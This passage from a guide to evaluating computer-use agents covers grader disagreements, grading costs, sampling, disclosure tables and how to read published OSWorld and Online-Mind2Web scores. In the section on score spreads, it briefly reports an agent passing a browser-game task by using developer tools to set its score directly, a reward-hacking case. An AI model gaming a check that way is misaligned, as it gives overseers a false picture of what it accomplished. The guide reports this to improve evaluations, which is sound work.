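Having three people grade every run and taking the majority verdict gives the same results as having two people grade every run and a third grade only the disputed ones, provided the third grader would give the same verdicts either way. When the first two agree, the third vote can't change the result. Having the third person grade every run adds 264 verdicts, or 42% more work. It shows how often all three agree and keeps graders from knowing which runs are in dispute, but for most evaluations those benefits aren't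 worth the extra work.

When one person breaks every tie, however, the score depends on that person's standards. Passing 30 of the 36 disputed runs instead of 20 would have raised the success rate by 3.3 points. The evaluator can reduce this risk by dividing the disputed runs among several people.

Graders discussed their disagreements in the studies by Lù and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, and in *RealGUINoise*. Discussion works well when one grader has overlooked something, such as a screenshot showing that the file is still unsaved, but less well when both saw the same evidence and interpreted the task differently. In that case the criterion is ambiguous, so the evaluator should clarify it and regrade that task for every agent.

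An "unclear" verdict makes sense when the record doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. Dong and colleagues used it for 5 of their 150 runs. Graders shouldn't use it to avoid difficult decisions, and the evaluator should publish the score with these runs counted first as failures and then as successes.

Leaving out disputed runs is riskier. *LPS-Bench* excluded six of its 216 runs because the two graders disagreed, then compared its judge model with people on the other 210. The judge matched them on 202, or 96.2%, but the test no longer contained the cases that people found hardest. Excluding disputed runs can also raise or lower a success rate. Dropping the 36 disputed runs from the worked example leaves 150 successes in 264 runs, or 56.8%, almost the same as before. But if the third grader had passed only six of the disputed runs, the full result would have been 52%, and leaving them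 out would have inflated the score by nearly five points.

When two graders disagree, the best default is to have a third settle the dispute with an independent verdict. This adds only 6% to the work of two graders.

### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues carried out the best-known human evaluation of GUI agents for Online-Mind2Web. They ran six agents on 300 tasks each. At least two graders judged each run, and a third settled conflicts, so the study needed at least 3,600 verdicts. The graders saw the task, the list of actions and the screenshots.

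| Agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

WebJudge's 85.7% agreement on these runs compares the judge model with the final human verdict, not two graders with each other.

These results were much lower than the developers' published scores, which were close to 90% on WebVoyager for both Operator and Browser Use. Lenient grading explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. On Browser Use's 300 runs, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o agreed with human graders 71.3% of the time. Even if every disagreement had been a false pass, the judge would have given the agent a success rate of only 58.7%. If the judge was about as lenient on WebVoyager's own tasks, grading can account for at most 29 of the 60 missing percentage points. The rest must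 come from harder tasks and a stricter set-up. Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search and stopped Browser Use after 25 steps.

The finding that several newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, calls for some caution. Three of the paper's authors had also worked on SeeAct, and it beat the next three agents by only two, five and eight tasks, margins that a few generous verdicts or a little luck could produce. These margins don't show that SeeAct is better than those three agents, but it is fair to conclude that they hadn't improved much on it.

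### A laboratory's own evaluation, and the current leaderboard

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes how the company tested its own model on the same benchmark. Three people independently judged each task, and the majority decided. Each person answered a single question covering whether the agent had followed all the instructions, completed the task and given a correct answer. The benchmark's organisers then checked the results. The model scored 69.0%.

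Google DeepMind also had an outside company, Browserbase, compare its model with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Browserbase ran all three on the same tasks with the same harness, and people judged the outcomes. This comparison is better evidence for a ranking than three companies' separate announcements, since each company may set up and grade its tests differently.

Scores have since risen close to 100%. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Handoff, an agent from the company Hark, at 97.7% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3%. At this level, small grading errors matter. Handoff failed only about seven of the 300 tasks, so if graders had wrongly passed 2% of its successes, the true number of failures would be nearly twice as high. Differences of a point or less between the leading agents aren't enough to rank them.

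### Graders with a stake in the result

The usual objection to human grading is that researchers often grade their own system. They know what their agent was trying to do and may give it the benefit of the doubt. Hiding the agent's identity helps, but people who have worked on an agent for months will probably recognise its behaviour. If a team has to use its own members, at least one of the two graders should come from outside the project, and outsiders should break ties.

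Paid graders are more independent, but not completely. The company Careerflow grades Online-Mind2Web runs as the benchmark's official partner. The agent's developer pays the fee, and Careerflow donates part of it to the OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which runs the benchmark. The fee doesn't depend on the score, but a company that wants repeat customers still has some reason to avoid being harsh. The OSU NLP Group publishes task-level human labels, so others can regrade a random sample. Evaluators who publish labels should also release the trajectories, because nobody can check a verdict from the label alone.

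### Long trajectories and hidden results

Grader fatigue is a problem because some agents produce very long records. Operator's trajectories on Online-Mind2Web often had more than 100 screenshots. At ten seconds per screenshot, a grader would need about 17 minutes to review 100 of them. For three of the six agents, failed runs were nearly twice as long as successful ones. Tired graders may skip through the middle of long runs and miss the step that decides the outcome. These mistakes could raise or lower an agent's score, and would most affect the agents with the longest runs.

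Short sessions limit graders' fatigue, and shuffling the runs keeps one agent from always being graded last. The evaluator can also have graders regrade a few runs, without telling them, to see whether their verdicts change. Detailed criteria direct graders' attention to the steps that matter. A judge model could pick out the relevant screenshots, but graders shouldn't see its reasoning because it can lead them to change their verdicts.

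Cui and colleagues point out that people, like judge models, struggle with results that never appear on the screen. Lù and colleagues let their experts open the test environment when the screenshots weren't enough. Shi and colleagues rebuild the final state of a run by replaying its recorded actions on a fresh machine. This works only if the replay ends in the same state every time, so they removed tasks where it didn't, for example because of unexpected pop-up windows. Saving a copy of the machine at the end of each run is simpler and more reliable. Neither method is possible on live websites, so the harness has to capture the order page or booking confirmation before it disappears.

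### What grading costs

Careerflow charges $3,500 to grade one full set of 300 trajectories, or just under $12 each, and $10 for each trajectory after that. Running two agents three times on every task produces 1,800 trajectories, which would cost $18,500 to grade.

Whether grading is expensive depends on the cost of the runs. In the GUI-HARVEST study, running GPT-5 on 361 OSWorld tasks cost about $79, so grading those runs would cost more than 40 times as much. One pass through the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800. Grading at $12 per run would add $1,300, or about a sixth, although such long runs would probably cost more to grade.

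Having one person grade every run and a second person grade only a sample saves money. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* did this for three agents, with a second verdict on 30% of the runs, spread across task types. For 300 runs, this takes 390 verdicts instead of 600. But it finds and settles disputes only within the sample. If graders would disagree on 12% of all runs, about 25 questionable verdicts remain among the 210 runs that only one person graded.

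### Grading a random sample

When having even one person grade every run is too expensive, people can grade a random sample and a checker or judge can cover the rest. The evaluator sorts the runs by agent and automatic verdict. With three agents, this gives six groups, one of passes and one of failures for each agent. The evaluator draws the same number of runs at random from each group, taking at most one run per task and covering a range of applications. A program with a published random seed should make the draw, so that nobody can suspect the evaluator of choosing convenient cases. Two people grade the sample in the usual way.

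The human check of the judge in *CUA-Universe* used a design of this kind, with 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs from each application.

Grading equal numbers of passes and failures lets graders find both kinds of error, but the sample no longer resembles the full set of runs. Suppose an agent makes 900 runs and a judge passes 810 of them, or 90%. People grade 30 of the passes and 30 of the failures, and find that 27 of the passes are correct and 6 of the failures were really successes. Counting successes in the sample gives 33 out of 60, or 55%, which is far too low because failures make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the runs. The correction formula from the previous section weights each group by its share of all runs and gives 83%.

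The standard error of this estimate is about 5 points, and nearly all of it comes from the passes. Grading 50 passes and 10 failures takes the same work and reduces the standard error to about 4 points. An evaluator who mainly wants an accurate score for a strong agent should therefore grade more passes and fewer failures, but 10 failures are too few to measure how often the judge wrongly rejects a run.

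When an evaluation has no automatic verdict to sort runs by, the evaluator can sample tasks instead of runs and have people grade every agent's attempt at each sampled task. All the agents are then graded on the same tasks, so the evaluator can still compare them task by task.

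## Writing the report and reading published scores

After judging the runs, the evaluator has to publish the score with enough detail for others to check it and compare their own agents with it. The details fit on one page. The last column below shows example entries for an agent called Tern, with all names and numbers invented.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent and model | harness version, exact model, reasoning effort | Tern 2.0 with model M-4 of 3 November 2026, medium effort |
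| Tools | what the agent sees and may use | screenshots at 1920 by 1080 pixels, mouse, keyboard, terminal; no accessibility tree |
| Tasks | version, number, exclusions | Office Set 1.2, 100 of 104 tasks; four left out before the first run because they need a live website |
| Cap | number, unit, runs that reached it | 100 actions, counting shell commands and waits but not screenshots; 9 runs |
| Timeout | length, runs that reached it | 45 minutes; 4 runs, all failures |
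| Runs | number per task | 3 per task, 300 in total |
| Averaging | how runs become a score | mean within each task, then over tasks; no best-of-several |
| Void runs and refusals | number, reasons, treatment | 5 void runs (4 provider outages, 1 machine that didn't start), all repeated; 2 refusals, both failures |
| Cost | dollars, price date, tokens | $0.42 per run at prices of 1 December 2026; 60,000 uncached input, 900,000 cached input and 12,000 output tokens |
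| Verdicts | method and agreement | two graders on every run, agent's name hidden; same verdict on 273 of 300 (kappa 0.81), third grader for the other 27 |
| Score | rate and interval | 62.0%, 95% interval from 54% to 70%; all three runs succeeded on 48 tasks |
| Configurations tried | number, and on which tasks | 3 effort settings, on 30 separate development tasks |
| Trajectories | what others can download | all 305, including void runs, with each grader's votes |

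These entries let readers do their own calculations. Tern's 300 runs cost $126 and 186 of them succeeded, which works out to $0.68 per success. If the published votes showed that both graders passed 172 runs, the score would be 57% with all 27 disputed runs counted as failures and 66% with all of them counted as successes.

The report needs an entry for refusals because some providers pass a request to another model when a safety filter blocks the first one. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the effect on tests that don't use a graphical interface. Fable 5.1 scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two older Claude models as substitutes, but 79.0% when every task on which a substitute helped was counted as a failure. On SRE Bench, where substitutes helped on 195 of 262 tasks, the same recount lowered the score from 22.9% to 10.7%.

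### Full completion and partial credit

Each task in *OSWorld 2.0* has weighted checkpoints. The partial score is the share of credit an agent earns on each task, averaged across tasks. The binary score, or full completion rate, is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint.

Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) describes three agents' attempts at a task that involves booking the vaccinations a patient still needs. The patient has had three hepatitis B doses, but too close together, so a fourth is due. Sai, Simular's own agent, made all four bookings and scored 1.0. Claude Opus 4.7 counted three doses, treated hepatitis B as complete and made only three bookings, scoring 0.4. GPT-5.6 Sol typed the patient's name as "Jennifer" instead of "Jeniffer" and scored 0. If one agent had produced these results on three tasks, its average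 score with partial credit would be 47% and its full completion rate 33%. Partial credit can also differ from the share of work done, since three of the four bookings earned less than half the points.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, which can be split in the same way. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points, and the other 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks it left unfinished. It therefore earned an average of 43% of the credit on the unfinished tasks.

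Partial scores and full completion rates can rank agents differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score was 33.9% at medium effort and 41.5% at maximum effort, but its full completion rate was 9.3% at medium and 8.3% at maximum, a difference of one task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 with batched actions had almost the same partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

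Epoch AI charts full completion rates, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial scores, which distinguish between them better. Partial scores help developers detect progress on tasks that no agent can finish yet, but buyers need to know how often an agent completes the whole task, so an evaluator should publish both.

### Headline scores above 70%

In August 2026, Simular announced that Sai had scored 73% on *OSWorld 2.0* and called this partial score a success rate. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) took it to mean that Sai could handle about three quarters of such tasks without human help. A company planning on that basis would expect 270 unfinished jobs in every 1,000, but Sai's full completion rate of 28.25% implies about 720.

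A laboratory's own documents can also describe scores misleadingly. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on the model's tests, Anthropic calls the model's 70.57% score a "first-attempt success rate". It is almost certainly a partial-completion score, because Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, measured 68.3% partial and 31.4% full completion for the same model.

The table gives the details behind five headline scores. All five come from the developers' own runs.

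| System | Partial score | Full completion | Tasks | Cap and runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | not given | release before August 2026 | 500 steps, mean of five runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | offline subset of the August release | not given with the score; best effort setting |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | *OSWorld 2.0*, 108 tasks | not given |
| Sai, October update | 77.3% | 41.7% | release 2.1 | not given |
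| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release with later fixes | 500 steps, mean of five runs |

The harnesses also differ. Sai combines several models and writes code to carry out longer parts of a task, while the other entries each test one model.

Published scores for Opus 5 show how much such conditions matter. Besides the two scores above, OpenAI cites a run by the benchmark's authors on the offline subset, and Anthropic tested the model again for the Fable 5.1 system card. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard has a second entry at maximum effort, which is a result on release 2.1 according to Simular's update.

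| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Partial score | Full completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snorkel AI, first entry | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Benchmark's authors, offline subset | 70.2% | not given |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 system card | 70.6% | not given |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 system card | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Snorkel AI, second entry | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The partial scores for this one model differ by up to 9.4 points, more than the 7.3 points between the highest and lowest headline scores. Some of the spread comes from repairs to the tasks and the grading. In one task Simular describes, the agent had to reach a target score in a browser game. Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools, set the score to 150 directly and submitted it. The older checker passed that run, but the current one gives zero to any run that uses those tools.

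Readers can also use simple arithmetic to spot missing details. On 108 tasks, 47 successes make 43.5% and 48 make 44.4%, so the leaderboard's 44.33% can't come from a single run of all 108. It matches 43 successes on 97 tasks. If the other 11 tasks returned no result, counting them as failures would give 39.8%, close to Anthropic's 39.6%. An average over several runs could also explain the 44.33%, so a reader would have to ask Snorkel AI how many tasks and runs it covers.

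Some published comparisons are fair. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the same repaired tasks, five times each, and they fully completed 41.7%, 39.6% and 36.1%. The gap between the first two is about two tasks, which luck could explain. Anthropic also scored a task as zero when a safeguard interrupted either Fable model, which probably lowered those two models' scores.

In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 72.6%, Opus 5 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% on the same offline tasks. OpenAI reports the best result from any effort setting for its own models, so Astra's lead over Sol is better supported than its lead over Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 69.2% on those tasks, but Steel.dev notes that this is the best of three runs. If identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three will exceed the true mean by about 1.7 points on average.

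On release 2.1, Sai and Opus 5 have nearly equal partial scores, 77.3% and 77.7%. These results don't include scores for Fable 5.1 and Astra on the same test, so they don't show which of those two is better.

### Scores on OSWorld-Verified

A score on OSWorld-Verified may still be self-reported, because "Verified" refers to the repaired tasks. The *OSWorld* maintainers list self-reported scores separately from the results of their own runs. To get on the verified list, developers normally publish the agent's code, report on how it works and let the maintainers run it. An institution the maintainers trust can instead send its monitoring data and trajectories.

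R&D World (2026) collected scores from Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's launch materials. It lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. For GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench score the table names the harness, but the OSWorld-Verified row gives only the percentages. Readers who want the missing details have to look for them in the original documents. Results for other agents, described in earlier sections, suggest how much each detail could matter:

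| Missing detail | Possible effect |
| --- | --- |
| cap of 50 or 100 steps | 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro in VLAA-GUI |
| harness | 7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro at 100 steps |
| one attempt or the best of ten | 7 points for Agent S3 |
| 361 or 369 tasks | 2 points, if the eight Google Drive tasks count as failures |
| a single run of each task | 2 points either way, for an agent as unstable as GPT-5 |

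Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about six tasks, too few to show that Fable 5 is better. It leads GPT-5.5 by about 23 tasks, which is probably more than chance variation between runs would produce. But a different harness or step limit could account for most of that gap, so the two developers' scores alone are weak evidence that Fable 5 ranks above GPT-5.5. For Fable 5, the 86.0% on Yutori's copy of the official results is the better figure to quote, because that list includes the step limit and the number of runs.

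### The human score of 72%

The human score on OSWorld comes from computer science students who had basic software skills but hadn't seen the tasks or the applications before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, which is exactly 267 of 369 and suggests one pass-or-fail result per task. *OSWorld* limited the agents to 15 steps but apparently set no comparable limit for the students, who took 15 minutes or more on some tasks.

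In December 2025, Simular (2025) announced that its Agent S had outperformed humans. This claim rests on the best-of-ten score of 72.6% discussed earlier, so the agent and the humans weren't compared under equal conditions. Even without other problems, a single result on each of 369 tasks leaves a 95% interval of about 68% to 77% around that score.

Scores of 85% or more are clearly above the students' result, and Aggarwal and colleagues describe recent scores as far above the human reference, but this doesn't show that the agents are better than people at this work. The students worked on the tasks before the 2025 repairs, and if checker errors caused a fifth of their 102 failures, their true score was about 78%. People who use a spreadsheet program every day would probably do better than students opening it for the first time. As Epoch AI points out, even a near-perfect score would only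 show that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux.

A more accurate claim would be that an agent scored 85% on the repaired tasks, while students new to the software scored 72% on the original ones. To compare the agent with people directly, the evaluator would have to test people on the repaired tasks with the same checkers. Assuming five minutes per task, two experienced users could each do a random 100 tasks in about 17 hours combined.

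*OSWorld 2.0* doesn't support an "above human" claim either. Two people completed each task during development, and the team removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous. These checks make it likely that the tasks are possible, but they don't measure how often an ordinary skilled worker would succeed.

### A minimum protocol for a small team

Suppose three people want to compare two agents on short office tasks, and they have 100 tasks with checkers. The hours in this plan are rough estimates.

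| Work | Runs | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write down the settings, the success criteria and the rules for void runs | 0 | 4 |
| Test the harness and checkers on 20 development tasks | 40 | 8 |
| Run both agents three times on each of the 100 tasks | 600 | 2 |
| Replace void runs | up to 20 | 0 |
| Check a sample of verdicts | 0 | 18 |
| Calculate the results and fill in the disclosure table | 0 | 4 |
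| Total | up to 660 | 36 |

At $0.50 per run, the model calls cost about $330. For the manual check, the team draws 25 passes and 25 failures from each agent, with no more than one run per task. Two people grade each of these 100 runs and the third settles perhaps 12 disagreements, for a total of 212 verdicts at five minutes each. The sample is large enough to expose a badly faulty checker but too small to correct the score precisely. With the error rates from the earlier worked example, the correction would add about 3.6 points of standard error.

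As in the earlier example with 100 tasks, this plan can reliably detect a gap of about 11 points. If money is short, the team should first drop any extra agents or effort settings, since each would add 300 runs and about nine hours of grading.

The team should cut repeated runs next. Running every task once, and a random 30 tasks twice more, takes 320 runs instead of 600. For agents as unstable as Qwen3-VL-32B, this raises the smallest gap the team can reliably detect to about 14 points. Halving the number of tasks but keeping three runs of each would save about as much and raise that gap to 16 points, so the team should cut tasks last.

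If time is a tighter constraint than money, evaluators can have the second grader judge only 30% of the sample, which saves six or seven hours. They should still test the harness, hide the agents' names and check passes as well as failures, because these steps take little effort and prevent errors that more runs would not fix.

A team that only wants to know roughly where its agent ranks among published ones can use the 50 OSWorld tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues selected to preserve the ranking. The same method needed 52 of the 63 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, so it saves little there. A team that can't afford any runs can still regrade published ones, because the OSWorld maintainers and Simular have both put trajectories on Hugging Face. Two people could check 50 of the shorter OSWorld runs in about eight hours.
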